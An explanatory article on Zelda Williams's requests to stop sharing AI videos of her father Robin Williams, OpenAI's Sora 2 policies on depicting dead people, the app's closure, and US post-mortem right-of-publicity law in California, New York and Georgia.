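# Zelda Williams's 2025 plea to stop sharing AI videos of Robin Williams

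## What did Zelda Williams ask people to stop, and who joined her?

On 6 October 2025 the American film-maker Zelda Williams asked people on Instagram to stop sending her AI-generated videos of her father, the actor and comedian Robin Williams, who died in 2014. Six days earlier, OpenAI had released Sora 2, which generates short videos with sound from written descriptions. Sora's users had quickly begun to make deepfakes of dead celebrities, which are realistic AI videos that show real people doing or saying things they never did. Relatives of several other dead public figures complained in the same month. Their complaints contributed to a dispute about who controls a dead person's likeness (their recognisable face, body or voice). The Williams family protested again in August and September 2026.

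Robin Williams won an Oscar, starred in *Good Morning, Vietnam*, *Dead Poets Society* and *Mrs Doubtfire*, and voiced the Genie in Disney's *Aladdin*. He died by suicide at 63. The Independent's *Robin Williams’ daughter begs fans to stop sending her AI videos* notes that his autopsy revealed Lewy body dementia, an incurable brain disease. Zelda Williams, one of his three children, was 36 when she wrote the post and had directed the horror comedy *Lisa Frankenstein* (2024).

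### The post

Most outlets date the post to Monday 6 October, but Axios' *OpenAI's Sora deepfakes of Robin Williams, George Carlin spark outrage* dates it to Tuesday. The difference may be because Williams published it as an Instagram story, which normally disappears after 24 hours.

Zelda Williams first addressed the people who had been forwarding clips to her. "Please, just stop sending me AI videos of Dad," she wrote, as quoted in *Zelda Williams says ‘stop sending me AI videos of Dad’* (Smith, 2025). She told them they were wrong to think she wanted to see the videos or would come to understand them. Anyone trying to provoke her was wasting their effort, she said, because she had "seen way worse" and would restrict the account and move on. She then asked people with any decency to "stop doing this to him and to me, to everyone even".

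The opening line of Zelda Williams's message asks fans only to stop sending her AI videos of her father, but a later line asks them not to make such videos of him or anyone else. Press accounts tended to pick one request or the other. TheWrap's *Robin Williams’ Daughter Begs Fans to Stop Sending Her AI Videos* described a plea to stop sending clips, while an NPR story carried by Michigan Public (2025) reported that she asked the public to stop making them. Most headlines mentioned only the narrower request to stop sending them.

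One of her reasons was her father's wishes. She said the videos were "NOT what he'd want", and there is some independent evidence for this. PC Gamer's *Zelda Williams ethers AI 'tributes' to her dead dad* recalled his quarrel with Disney over *Aladdin*. Accounts differ, but he reportedly insisted that the studio not use his voice to sell merchandise, Disney sold toys that spoke his lines anyway, and its chief executive sent him a Picasso as an apology. The quarrel shows how he felt about advertising, but it is only indirect evidence of how he would have felt about a fan's clip on TikTok. His legal restriction on the posthumous use of his image is better evidence.

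She also objected to what the videos do to the people in them. They shrink a real person's legacy to "this vaguely looks and sounds like them so that's enough", she wrote, so that others can turn out "TikTok slop" by "puppeteering" the dead. (Slop is the usual word for low-quality, mass-produced AI material.) She told the makers that they were making "over-processed hotdogs out of the lives of human beings", not art, and hoping for "a little thumbs up". Her complaint about vague likenesses loses force as the models improve, but her objection to puppeteering would apply even to a perfect likeness of Robin Williams, because someone else would still be choosing his lines.

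In a closing note about AI in general, Williams asked people to stop calling it "the future", because she said it was "badly recycling and regurgitating the past". She compared the audience to the victims in *The Human Centipede*, a 2009 horror film in which a surgeon sews captives together in a line so that each must swallow what the one ahead has digested. She placed viewers of AI videos at the end of that line, while "the folks at the front" laugh. She did not say who those folks were. She probably meant AI companies, and this is the closest the post comes to accusing one. The only technology company it names is TikTok, and it does not mention OpenAI or Sora.

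### Sora 2 and the clips of Robin Williams

Reporters connected the post with OpenAI's Sora 2 model, which had been released a week earlier, on 30 September 2025, together with a phone app called Sora. According to OpenAI's launch post, *Sora 2 is here* (2025), the model could produce dialogue and sound effects in time with the picture, and people could use the app to make clips, rework each other's and scroll through a feed of new ones. The Star's *OpenAI launches Sora 2 with TikTok-style app* (2025) compared the app to TikTok in its headline. At first the app was available only by invitation, on iPhones in the United States and Canada. Clips lasted ten seconds, as Axios' *OpenAI's Sora app lets friends swap AI video cameos* (2025) reported on launch day, and users made them from a written prompt or a photo with no people in it.

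The app had a feature for putting real, living people into videos, which OpenAI first called a cameo and later renamed a "character". The user followed instructions to make one short video and audio recording, which the app used to check their identity and capture their face and voice. The user then chose who else could put them in a video. They could view any video that included them, even another person's unpublished draft, and could delete it or withdraw permission at any time. OpenAI described this as control of one's likeness "end-to-end".

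Only a living person can record a cameo, and OpenAI did not require one for videos of the dead. The company barred videos of living public figures without their consent, but it told PCMag that it allowed "historical figures", which Smith called "somewhat of a loophole". Within days, users had made videos of Michael Jackson performing stand-up comedy, Stephen Hawking doing tricks in his wheelchair, and the naturalist Steve Irwin tackling the stingray that killed him.

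The Robin Williams clips were mild by comparison. In one, he seems to meet a stranger by chance on a park bench and answers questions about his career. The Independent, citing the Guardian, described two others, a fake Apple advertisement and an invented awards-show exchange with the late actress Betty White.

NPR was the most definite that Sora had been used to recreate Robin Williams. It credited its pictures to Sora, and their caption, in Michigan Public's *Hollywood pushes OpenAI for consent* (2025), states that OpenAI's technology recreated Williams, the rapper Tupac Shakur and the children's television host Fred Rogers. The origin of the TikTok clips is less certain. PetaPixel's *Robin Williams’ Daughter Condemns Sora 2 AI Videos of Her Late Father* says only that they "appear" to come from Sora 2. Sora put a visible watermark on downloaded videos, which should have settled the question,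 but PetaPixel does not mention whether these clips had one. PC Gamer's writer easily made videos of celebrities with Sora 2, so the tool could have made the clips, but his test does not show that it did.

It is unclear whether these were the clips people had been sending Zelda Williams. PC Gamer presented the park-bench scene as an example of what "sparked" her post but gave no evidence for this, and she didn't describe any particular video.

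Two accounts describe objections to OpenAI or Sora that nothing in Williams's quoted words supports. Axios reported that the Williams and Carlin families had "urged OpenAI" to restrict deepfakes of their relatives. *Families Condemn OpenAI Sora for AI-Generated Deepfake Videos of Deceased Celebrities*, an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, says the two families criticised Sora itself, in a summary that the OECD labels as AI-generated. Smith was more careful, writing that the timing of the post was "not a coincidence". The BBC's *Robin Williams' daughter pleads for people to stop sending AI videos* mentioned neither Sora nor OpenAI. It connected the post with a trend of animating photographs of dead relatives and with recent unease over Tilly Norwood, a computer-generated "actress".

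The reporters who linked her post to Sora were probably right, though the link is their inference. She posted six days after Sora's launch, when feeds were filling with AI videos of dead celebrities, and she complained about that kind of video. In October 2025 she asked people to behave better and did not ask a company to change its rules.

### Her statements of 2021 and 2023

Zelda Williams had made a similar request four years earlier, about a video that involved no AI. On 12 October 2021 the actor Jamie Costa posted a five-minute scene on YouTube in which he played Robin Williams on the day in 1982 when Williams learned that his friend, the comedian John Belushi, had died of an overdose. It drew nearly 4.5 million views within days, and admirers kept forwarding it to Zelda. *Zelda Williams asks people to stop sending viral video of her father* (Nugent, 2021) reported that she had no quarrel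 with Costa, whom she called "SUPER talented", but found it "weird" that strangers were "spamming" her with an impression of her late father on one of his saddest days. She later explained that the clip had made her uncomfortable and that "being projected upon" could be exhausting, according to the Los Angeles Times' *For Zelda Williams, SAG-AFTRA’s battle against ‘horrendous’ AI is personal* (2023).

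She objected to being sent such things before Sora existed, and her objection does not depend on how they were made. In 2021, a good performance by a human actor wore her down too, once enough people had sent it to her, and no rule about AI could have helped. In 2025, a rule at OpenAI could have reduced the number of clips, but the senders would still have believed she would enjoy them.

During the 2023 actors' strike, Zelda Williams made a different argument, that AI recreations harm both dead performers, who cannot consent, and working performers, who lose parts. SAG-AFTRA, the American screen actors' union, had been on strike since July, partly over the use of AI, and she posted a statement in support around the start of October. She admitted she was "not an impartial voice". For years she had watched people try to train models to recreate "actors who cannot consent, like Dad", and she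 had already heard AI make his voice "say whatever people want". She found this "personally disturbing" but thought the consequences went well beyond her own feelings, because living actors deserved the chance to create characters and voice cartoons themselves.

Williams's 2025 post doesn't use the word "consent" or mention working actors. It focuses instead on her own distress and her contempt for the AI videos. She already had a low opinion of such recreations in 2023, when she called them "at their very best, a poor facsimile of greater people" and at their worst a "Frankensteinian monster".

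Not everyone who loved Robin Williams's work wanted the recreations to stop. In July 2025 Matthew Lawrence, who played his son in *Mrs Doubtfire*, told Entertainment Weekly that he would love to do "something really special" with the actor's voice using AI, if the family approved. Unlike the Sora clips, this would be a respectful project made with permission. Zelda Williams's statements give him little encouragement. She considers such recreations poor copies even "at their very best", and by her account her father cannot give the permission that would matter most.

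### The other families

Within about a week, relatives of other dead public figures had also objected. Some complained about what the videos showed, while others raised objections that would apply to any recreation, even a flattering one.

Ilyasah Shabazz, a daughter of the civil rights leader Malcolm X, had the most obvious reason to object to the content of the videos. The Washington Post described clips, summarised by Nusca in Fortune's technology newsletter, in which her father made crude jokes, wrestled with Martin Luther King Jr. and talked about defecating on himself. Shabazz called it "deeply disrespectful and hurtful" to see his image used in "such a cavalier and insensitive manner" when he had dedicated his life to truth. Taken literally, her objection is to the manner of the depiction and might not apply to a sober historical reconstruction. People of Color in Tech's *MLK And Malcolm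 X's Daughters Slam AI Depictions Of The Dead* (2025) reported a broader request, that users stop creating AI videos of her father. Unlike Zelda Williams, Shabazz also addressed developers, asking why they were not acting "with the same morality, conscience, and care" that they would want for their own families, as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI suspends Sora depictions of Martin Luther King Jr*.

Kelly Carlin, the daughter of the comedian George Carlin, was getting emails every day about AI videos that used her father's likeness. She wrote on Bluesky that "we are doing our best to combat it" but that it was "overwhelming, and depressing". In the part of the post that Axios quoted, she didn't complain that any particular video was obscene or cruel.

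Kelly Carlin had already given her reasons in an earlier case involving her father, George Carlin, who died in 2008. In January 2024, the makers of a comedy podcast released *George Carlin: I'm Glad I'm Dead*, an hour-long special in which an AI imitation of his voice performed new material. Kelly Carlin manages his estate, and Nover noted in *Will comedy deepfakes generate laughs or lawsuits?* that she had not given permission. She rejected the special even though it was closer to homage than to mockery. In a statement printed by Fortune (2024), she wrote, "No machine will ever replace his genius," and directed anyone who wanted the real Carlin to his 14 existing specials. The estate sued for copyright infringement that month, and the video went offline after the filing, the ABA Journal reported.

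Zelda Williams's case is closer to Carlin's than to Shabazz's. A clip of her father chatting on a bench does not degrade anyone the way the Malcolm X clips did, and a later PC Gamer article conceded that the Williams "tributes" were "less obviously grim". A filter that blocked only cruel or obscene videos would have addressed much of Shabazz's objection to the clips of her father, but it would have allowed the bench clip.

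There is little public record of how several other families responded. One Sora video showed the basketball player Kobe Bryant aboard a helicopter, an allusion to the 2020 crash that killed him, his daughter and seven others. Another imitated police body-camera footage of the singer Whitney Houston, apparently drunk. These are among the cruellest clips that reporters described, yet neither family appears to have complained in public at the time. Nusca counted the family of the television painter Bob Ross among the unhappy ones but quoted none of its members. The King family voiced both kinds of objection. Bernice King endorsed Zelda Williams's plea on her own father's behalf with the words "Please stop", and his estate complained to OpenAI of "disrespectful depictions".

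## How did OpenAI change its rules on dead people, and did the videos stop?

When OpenAI released Sora 2 on 30 September 2025, its published rules seemed to forbid videos of Robin Williams and Martin Luther King Jr. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), the model's safety document, said that Sora would not turn written prompts into videos of public figures, and that it would block videos of real people unless they had consented by recording a cameo. *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025), OpenAI's page for the general public, contained a looser promise to "take measures to block depictions of public figures". Neither document distinguished between living and dead people.

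OpenAI tested Sora's safety filters, but none of the results it published concern depictions of the dead. Using thousands of prompts that testers had used to provoke forbidden material, it measured how much of the unsafe video the filters caught. The results cover sexual content with and without a real person's likeness, self-harm, violence and gore, political persuasion, and extremism or hate. The filters caught between 95.1% and 99.7% of the unsafe videos, depending on the category. Some of the King clips might have counted as hate, but a video of Robin Williams chatting on a park bench fits none of these categories, so the scores don't show whether Sora would make one.

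OpenAI told PCMag in the first days of October, "We do allow the generation of historical figures," as quoted in Slashdot's *Sora's Controls Don't Block All Deepfakes or Copyright Infringements*. The company evidently took "public figures" and "real people" to mean living ones, although it had not written that down. It also published no clear definition of a historical figure, which in practice seems to have meant any famous person who had died.

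On 8 October OpenAI offered the first exception. A spokesperson told Axios that there were "strong free speech interests" in letting users depict historical figures, but that representatives of public figures who were "recently deceased" could ask the company not to use their likeness. This was an opt-out rule, meaning that a likeness could be used until the rights holder objected. OpenAI did not define "recently". Robin Williams had been dead for 11 years and George Carlin for 17, so neither family could tell from the wording whether it qualified.

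The offer was also odd because it applied to the use of a likeness in "Sora cameos", which the dead cannot record. OpenAI presumably meant any Sora video.

### The King videos

King died in 1968, so nobody could call him recently deceased, yet his estate was the one that won a public concession.

Sora users had made demeaning videos of Martin Luther King Jr. In one, which Engadget described from a Washington Post report, he made monkey noises during his "I Have a Dream" speech. Others showed him stealing from a grocery store or speeding away from police, according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI blocks MLK Jr. videos on Sora after 'disrespectful depictions'*, an NPR story. Some were merely silly, such as a clip mentioned in UATL's *In the age of AI, MLK Jr. has a disturbing new life* (2025), in which he buys jewellery and shouts, "This was my dream all along."

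Martin Luther King Jr.'s daughter Bernice King, a lawyer and minister who runs the King Center, had already endorsed Zelda Williams's plea. *OpenAI pauses AI-generated deepfakes of Martin Luther King Jr. on Sora 2* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported that she called the use of her father's image "demeaning, disjointed" and wrote that many of the depictions "never rose to the level of free speech. They were foolishness." Her second remark answered the free-speech defence OpenAI had given Axios the week before. She added that her father had never been an elected official, that his image was not in the public domain, and that many states let estates control a dead person's likeness.

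The estate, a company called King, Inc., complained to OpenAI and asked it to act. Late on Thursday 16 October, the two announced in a joint statement on X that OpenAI had paused videos of King while it "strengthens guardrails for historical figures". They didn't explain what the new guardrails would be. Engadget pointed out that a pause implies the videos might return. OpenAI doesn't seem to have announced either their return or a permanent ban before the app closed six months later.

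In the same statement OpenAI set out a general position on depicting historical figures. It repeated that there were strong free speech interests in doing so, but now said that "public figures and their families should ultimately have control" over the use of their likeness. Authorised representatives or "estate owners" could ask OpenAI not to use a person's likeness in "Sora cameos". The earlier policy had also applied to cameos, but the new one was no longer limited to people who had "recently" died.

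OpenAI's rule did not match its stated principle that families should have control, because Sora did not have to ask them first. Users could still depict any dead person whose representatives had not objected. The statement also gave control to families but said that estates could complain. An estate holds a dead person's property and legal rights, and the people who run it may not be relatives. It was unclear whether a daughter with no authority over her father's estate could use the procedure. Quiroz-Gutierrez noted that it was also unclear how OpenAI would distinguish a public figure from a historical one, and whether each estate would have to make its own request.

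It is also doubtful that OpenAI really changed its policy when it dropped "recently". The Star's *AI resurrections of dead celebrities amuse and rankle* (2025), an AFP report from late December, still attributes the "recently deceased" wording to an OpenAI spokesman. OpenAI may have widened the rule for every estate in October and then described it carelessly, or it may have made an exception for King, and its public statements are consistent with both explanations.

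### A stricter rule for the living

On 20 October, four days after the King announcement, OpenAI issued another joint statement, this time about a living man, *Breaking Bad* star Bryan Cranston. Users had made videos of him without his permission, and he had alerted the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. The union, Cranston, two large talent agencies and an agents' association joined the statement. According to the text in Geek Therapy's *SAG-AFTRA, OpenAI, Bryan Cranston Collaborate to Ensure Voice and Likeness Protections* (2025), OpenAI's policy had required opt-in "from the start", meaning that Sora should not use a person's voice or likeness until they agreed. OpenAI expressed regret for the "unintentional generations". MacRumors' *OpenAI Strengthens Sora Protections Following Celebrity Deepfake Concerns* reported that the company had strengthened its guardrails and would respond "expeditiously"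 to complaints.

OpenAI's rule prohibited the Cranston videos but allowed users to depict King. OpenAI accepted some responsibility for the Cranston videos and blamed "some users" for the King videos. Better filters could in principle have prevented the videos of Cranston, but they could not have helped King's family until OpenAI decided to block depictions of him.

The opt-in rule was weaker in practice than it sounded. Earlier in October the two agencies, Creative Artists Agency and United Talent Agency, had opted their clients out of Sora 2, and United Talent called the app "exploitation, not innovation". An opt-in rule should have made opting out unnecessary for actors. The agencies may have been thinking of copyrighted characters and films, or they may have distrusted the filters. Cranston's experience suggests that such distrust would have been justified.

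MPR News (2025) reported that the policy gave "all artists, performers, and individuals" the right to decide whether and how Sora could simulate them. This right did not extend to the dead. *Forgiveness Before Permission*, a post on the University of Miami Law Review's website, noted that OpenAI still allowed depictions of dead celebrities after strengthening its guardrails. NPR reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had announced within days of the launch that rights holders would be able to opt in to depictions of their likenesses. By 8 October, however, OpenAI was describing an opt-out for the dead.

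### What the opt-out left to estates

An estate could object only to videos it knew about. In October 2025 Sora was still invitation-only, so an estate without an account had to rely on clips posted on other sites or sent in by strangers. Kelly Carlin, in effect, kept track of videos of her father through the emails she received about them every day.

The estate then had to show it was entitled to complain. OpenAI referred to "authorized representatives" but did not specify what proof they needed, and it does not appear to have published a procedure for these requests. According to its safety pages, users could report a video inside the app, and creators could request the removal of Sora output that infringed their work. The pages include no instructions for an estate that wanted to stop Sora from depicting someone.

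OpenAI does not appear to have published a list of blocked figures either. Ortutay and O'Brien (2025), in *OpenAI accused of ‘consistent and dangerous pattern’ rushing product to market*, reported that the company had also cracked down on videos of Michael Jackson and Fred Rogers after an outcry from estates and the actors' union, but did not report exactly what it had blocked. Creative Bloq found that OpenAI still allowed videos of John F. Kennedy, Queen Elizabeth II and Stephen Hawking after it paused those of King. The queen had died only three years earlier, so she fit "recently deceased" far better than King did. Her representatives may not have asked OpenAI to block videos of her.

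A successful request still left existing copies in circulation. Ortutay and O'Brien wrote that people typically make a Sora video in the app and then spread it on TikTok, Instagram, X and Facebook, where OpenAI cannot delete it. MPR News wrote that OpenAI had agreed to "take down" the King videos, but the joint statement announced a pause in making new ones. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Halts Depictions of MLK After ‘Disrespectful’ Videos* (2025) noted that someone had posted a fake video of King swearing during his most famous speech beneath the announcement.

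Some copies no longer showed where they came from. Sora put a moving logo on its videos, a small cloud with cartoon eyes, but 404 Media's *Sora 2 Watermark Removers Flood the Web* found half a dozen websites that would remove it. The reporters tried three, and all worked. OpenAI said its internal search tools could trace a video back to Sora "with high accuracy", but an estate with an unmarked clip would have needed the company's help to identify it. At launch, OpenAI promised a visible watermark on "all outputs", but by March 2026 it claimed one only for "many".

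There is little independent evidence on how well the blocks worked. 404 Media's *OpenAI Can't Fix Sora's Copyright Infringement Problem* found that familiar tricks still got round Sora's new guardrails and that Sora still produced Nintendo characters and the likenesses of real people. This gives reason to doubt that the block on King stopped every video of him, but the article mainly tested copyright filters. No reporter seems to have published a systematic attempt to make videos of King after 16 October.

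Videos of other dead people continued to circulate. On 22 December 2025, SpaceDaily's *AI resurrections of dead celebrities amuse and rankle*, another copy of the AFP report, described Queen Elizabeth II praising cheese puffs, Saddam Hussein carrying a gun into a wrestling ring and Pope John Paul II trying to skateboard. AFP attributed the clips to "apps such as" Sora, and some may have dated from the first weeks after Sora's launch, so the report doesn't show whether users were making fewer of them.

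The arrangement also favoured people with famous relatives. In November 2025 the American advocacy group Public Citizen demanded that OpenAI withdraw Sora 2. J.B. Branch, who wrote its letter, told Ortutay and O'Brien that the agreements with King's family and with Cranston were "all well and good if you're famous". He thought OpenAI could have made many of these design choices before the release. He was surely right about depictions of the dead, since the company already had a rule against depicting public figures and only needed to apply it to people who had died.

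### The end of Sora

OpenAI never added the opt-out to the main public account of its safeguards. *Creating with Sora safely* (23 March 2026) repeated almost word for word the company's launch promise to take measures against depictions of "public figures", except those of people who used the characters feature, formerly called cameos. It did not mention historical figures, estates or the dead. A relative who read only that page would not have learned that Sora could depict dead celebrities, or that anyone could ask OpenAI to stop this.

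By then the app also let users turn photographs of family and friends into videos if they declared they had "consent from people featured". OpenAI did not explain how this applied to a photograph of a dead parent. Read literally, the condition would rule out such a photograph, because the person in it can no longer consent.

The next day, 24 March, OpenAI announced that it was "saying goodbye to the Sora app", which closed on 26 April. The developer interface, which let other companies build the model into their own products, stayed open until 24 September.

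OpenAI gave no specific reason for closing Sora. Press reports blamed a shortage of computing power, high costs and a shift towards the company's core business products. Sora reportedly cost about $1 million a day to run, while its users fell from a peak of around a million to fewer than 500,000. Disney had agreed in December 2025 to license more than 200 of its characters for Sora. Its statement fits these reports, saying that it respected OpenAI's decision to leave video generation and "shift its priorities elsewhere", according to OPB's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora, the viral AI video app* (2026), an Associated Press story.

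The same story mentioned the outcry from estates but did not name it as a cause. Complaints about deepfakes may have made an expensive product less attractive to keep, but there is no evidence that the Williams family or any other caused the closure. The worst of the public dispute with the families had been five months earlier, and the reported costs and falling use are enough to explain the decision.

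### The Williams family in August and September 2026

Fakes of Robin Williams continued to circulate after the Sora app ended. In the week of 17 August 2026, his children Zak, Zelda and Cody revived his Instagram account, which had been silent since his birthday tribute to Zelda in July 2014. In a joint statement printed in Good Morning America's *Why Robin Williams' kids revived his Instagram account* (2026), they noted that this would have been his 75th year and promised a "safe, trusted place" for authentic stories, photographs and videos. Zelda admitted that the revival was "a little strange" but called it one of the best ways they had found to fight "rampant AI abuse of his voice and likeness on here".

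Unlike her plea of October 2025, the account let the family act without having to persuade strangers to behave better or a company to change its filters. It gives people who want to see Robin Williams something real to share. However, it cannot remove fakes, and it helps doubtful viewers only if they think to check it.

A month later, on 17 September, an account on X posted a clip that was meant to deceive. It described the clip as a private recording that Williams had made in 2013 and never intended for the public, and added the caption "They worship something much darker". Tech Times UK's *Robin Williams' Daughter Slams Late Actor's AI Video* (2026) reproduced the post, which used his voice as testimony for a conspiracy theory. Many of the 2025 clips, by contrast, were open fantasies or supposed tributes, and few viewers can have believed that Williams had really recorded them.

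Zelda Williams responded on 21 September. As quoted in Martinez, in *Robin Williams’ Daughter Zelda Calls Out Another AI Video of Actor*, she called the "private video" of her father discussing conspiracies "clearly AI, and not even particularly convincing AI". Any self-described fan who believed it must have watched his films on mute, she wrote, because the voice was "robotic and terrible". She told the person who had made it to "let him rest" and asked who was manipulating the public now, if the maker needed a dead man to make the case more convincing. According to Tech Times UK, she ended by writing that his death "does not mean he's now your puppet". (The same article presents several lines from her 2023 statement on the actors' strike as if they were new.)

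Neither article names the tool that produced the clip, and nobody appears to have identified who made it. The Sora app had been closed for almost five months when the clip surfaced, but the developer interface stayed open for another week, so the dates don't rule Sora out. Many other video generators were available, though, and nothing specifically points to OpenAI's.

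## What legal rights over a likeness survive death?

In the United States, legal protection of a dead person's likeness depends mainly on the right of publicity, which is the right to control certain uses, mostly commercial ones, of a person's name, voice and image. There is no federal right of publicity, and state laws differ on whether the right survives death. The law of the state where the person lived at death usually applies. *Who Owns You When You Die?* (Vogel, 2021) reports on a seminar where law professor Jennifer Rothman said that Connecticut and Massachusetts recognised no such right after death. She said Pennsylvania's lasted 30 years after death, but only for people who had commercialised their identities.

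Even for a famous person, rights over a likeness after death can depend on legal residence. Marilyn Monroe died at her home in Los Angeles, but her executors had told the tax authorities that she was a New York resident, and in 2012 a federal appeals court ruled that her successors could not claim otherwise. New York had no posthumous right when she died, so they could not rely on California's.

Defamation law, which protects reputations against false statements, is little help to relatives. Under the traditional American rule, the claim belongs to the person defamed, and nobody can defame the dead. Malcolm X's daughter Ilyasah Shabazz could not sue for libel merely because a video showed him making crude jokes. She would have to show that it damaged her own reputation.

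### California's older rule and the Carlin lawsuit

Robin Williams lived and died in California, where section 3344.1 of the Civil Code protects a dead person's likeness for 70 years. It applies to anyone whose name, voice, signature, photograph or likeness had commercial value when they died, or gained it because of their death. The legislature created the right in 1984. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Use of likeness* (2024), it was responding to a 1979 ruling about the Dracula actor Bela Lugosi, which some lawyers read as saying that rights over a likeness end at death.

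The statute, reprinted in AGORA's *California AB 1836* (2024), now contains two rules. The older one covers the use of a dead person's identity on merchandise or in advertising. Anyone who uses it without consent owes $750 or the actual damages, whichever is greater, plus any profits from the use not already counted in the damages. Books, plays, films and other entertainment are exempt, unless the use is so closely tied to a product that it amounts to an advertisement. A company would therefore need permission to use Mrs Doubtfire's face to advertise a nanny service, but this rule would not stop a film-maker from putting an imitation of Williams in a comedy.

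That exemption was an obstacle for George Carlin's estate when it sued the podcasters who made the AI comedy special in January 2024, since an hour of imitation stand-up is entertainment. The estate claimed a violation of Carlin's right of publicity and also copyright infringement, arguing that the podcasters had copied his recorded routines. The two sides settled that April, and the podcasters agreed to keep the special offline and not to use Carlin's voice or likeness again without the estate's approval. No judge ruled on either claim, so the case set no precedent for other families.

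### What AB 1836 added

In the same month as the Carlin suit, a California legislator introduced AB 1836, sponsored by the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. It added the second rule, which covers entertainment and took effect on 1 January 2025, as Wolff notes in *California Expands Its Post-Mortem Right of Publicity Law*. The rule makes people liable if they produce, distribute or make available a digital replica of a dead person's voice or likeness in an "expressive audiovisual work or sound recording" without consent. A digital replica is a highly realistic, computer-generated representation of a readily identifiable person who did not actually give the performance, or whose real performance has been materially altered. Violators owe at least $10,000, even if they had no commercial purpose.

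The exceptions are broad. No one needs consent for news, public affairs or sports coverage, for comment, criticism, scholarship, satire or parody, or for a fleeting or incidental use. Documentary, historical and biographical portrayals are also exempt, even if partly fictional, unless the maker intends the work to pass for an authentic recording and it does pass for one. The May 2024 draft exempted almost any portrayal of a person as themself, which would have covered most of the Robin Williams clips. The California Senate Judiciary Committee recorded that the legislator who wrote the bill had agreed to narrow that exemption.

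The 2024 amendment also left in place a sentence near the end of the statute that limits liability to uses in products, merchandise, services or advertising. Read literally, that sentence would cancel much of the new rule. A court would probably avoid a reading that made the amendment pointless, but a defendant could try the argument.

### New York and Georgia

New York's section 50-f protects a person's likeness for 40 years after death, but only if the person lived in the state when they died. Its rule on digital replicas is narrower and covers only performers, meaning people who regularly acted, sang, danced or played an instrument for a living.

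On 11 December 2025 Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amendment that strengthened the replica rule. MSK's *New York State Legislature's Preliminary Response to AI* (2025) explains that a family previously had to show that the replica was likely to make the public think the family had authorised it, and that a conspicuous disclaimer defeated the claim. The amendment removed the test and the disclaimer defence. It also extended the rule from fictional characters in scripted works to audiovisual works and sound recordings generally, although the user must know that the replica is unauthorised. Minimum damages stayed at $2,000.

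New York's exceptions still include satire, news and biography. According to the text in Counsel Stack's *Right of publicity*, they also include "a representation of a deceased performer as themself", except in a live musical performance. California rejected much the same wording in 2024. If Robin Williams had been a New Yorker, the clip of him chatting on a park bench would probably have been lawful in New York.

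New York's law also helps few families so far, because it applies only to people who died on or after 29 May 2021 (Ochoa, *New York’s New Post-Mortem Right of Publicity Law Comes Into Effect*). The 2025 amendment did not change that date. Malcolm X's daughter had one of the strongest complaints about Sora's content, but the statute gives her no claim because her father was killed in 1965, when he was living in Queens.

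Martin Luther King Jr. lived in Georgia, where the right comes from a court ruling. In 1982 the Georgia Supreme Court ruled on a company's unauthorized sale of plastic busts of King, holding that his right of publicity had passed to his heirs even though he had not exploited it commercially. King's estate therefore had a firm legal right to rely on when it complained to OpenAI in October 2025. But the ruling was about merchandise, and it is less clear whether it covers a free AI video of King.

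### Robin Williams's deed

Robin Williams made unusually careful plans for his likeness. According to Kingsley Napley's *Robin Williams’ brand protection* (2015), he signed a deed transferring his publicity rights to the Windfall Foundation, a charity he had created. The transfer also had a tax purpose, because it separated the value of the rights from the rest of his estate. If the foundation did not qualify for a charitable deduction, the rights could go to another charity.

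He also barred exploitation of the rights for 25 years after his death, until 11 August 2039. *Robin Williams' Publicity Rights*, a post on a Harvard law journal's website, reported that the bar covers advertisements and holograms for film and television. The Bar Association of San Francisco's *Williams' kids and wife continue the fight in San Francisco Superior Court* adds that the foundation, "not the Williams family", may exploit the rights for the remaining 45 years. It says a trust holds the rights until 2039, while Kingsley Napley treats the foundation as already holding them. On either account, his children do not control the rights.

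The deed supports Zelda Williams's statement that the AI videos were "NOT what he'd want". Robin Williams had thought about digital recreation and had turned down money that his heirs or his charity could have made from it. But he was restricting authorised, commercial uses, such as selling his hologram, and that does not show what he thought about a fan's free tribute. He also set the ban to expire in 2039, which he would probably not have done if he had wanted no recreations at all.

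Matthew Lawrence has suggested recreating Williams's voice with the family's approval. A commercial project would also need the foundation's approval, which the foundation seems unable to give until 2039.

### Who could sue over a free fan clip?

Suppose that in October 2025 a fan made the park-bench clip with Sora and posted it on TikTok, earning nothing. It is settled that California's law applies and protects Robin Williams's likeness until August 2084, and that the older rule gives no claim because the clip is neither merchandise nor advertising. Any claim would have to use the replica rule from AB 1836, and most of the legal steps under that rule are untested.

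The clip would have to be "highly realistic", and Zelda Williams's complaint that such videos only "vaguely" look and sound like their subjects would help the defendant dispute that. The clip would also have to be an "expressive" work. The statute does not define "expressive", but a short invented scene probably qualifies.

The fan's best defence is the exception for biographical portrayals. In the clip, Williams answers questions about his career, and a visible Sora watermark would make it hard to argue that the fan meant to pass it off as real. Whether an invented chat counts as biographical is untested. The exception would be much harder to apply to the September 2026 clip, which its poster presented as a private recording from 2013.

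Whoever received the rights under the deed can give or refuse consent. Children inherit a share only if the dead person did not transfer the rights, and Robin Williams did. The foundation or the trustee could therefore object, but Zelda Williams probably could not, unless they passed the rights to her. The statute makes violators liable to "any injured party", which might include her, but it measures actual damages by the loss to the person who controls the rights. This suggests that the legislature did not mean to cover relatives who lack those rights, though no court seems to have decided the point. Kelly Carlin is in a stronger position to object because she manages her father's estate.

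The rights holder must also register its claim with California's Secretary of State, and cannot recover damages for uses before it registers. Even then, it would have trouble proving a loss, because it cannot license Williams's likeness before 2039 and so loses no licensing income to a free clip. A lawsuit would be worth considering because of the $10,000 minimum in damages.

The fan is legally the simplest defendant because they produced the clip and made it available. But the fan may be anonymous, have no money, or live elsewhere, and the statute applies only to acts "occurring directly in this state".

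OpenAI is based in San Francisco, and its model generated the clip. No court has decided whether the company or the fan "produces" a video in the statute's sense. Technology companies raised the problem before the bill passed, in CCIA's *Joint Letter for CA AB 1836 Oppose* (2024), which argued that lawmakers should consider separately the developer who builds a system, the deployer who applies it and the user. The final text does not distinguish between them, so a court would have to.

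TikTok did not make the clip, but it did distribute it and make it available. Its main protection is federal.

### Platform immunity

If sued, TikTok would rely on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law that generally prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of material someone else provided. The law has an exception for intellectual property, but federal appeals courts disagree about whether this includes state publicity rights. The court covering California held in 2007 that it does not, while the court covering Pennsylvania held in 2021 that it does. A publicity claim against TikTok in a California federal court would therefore probably fail.

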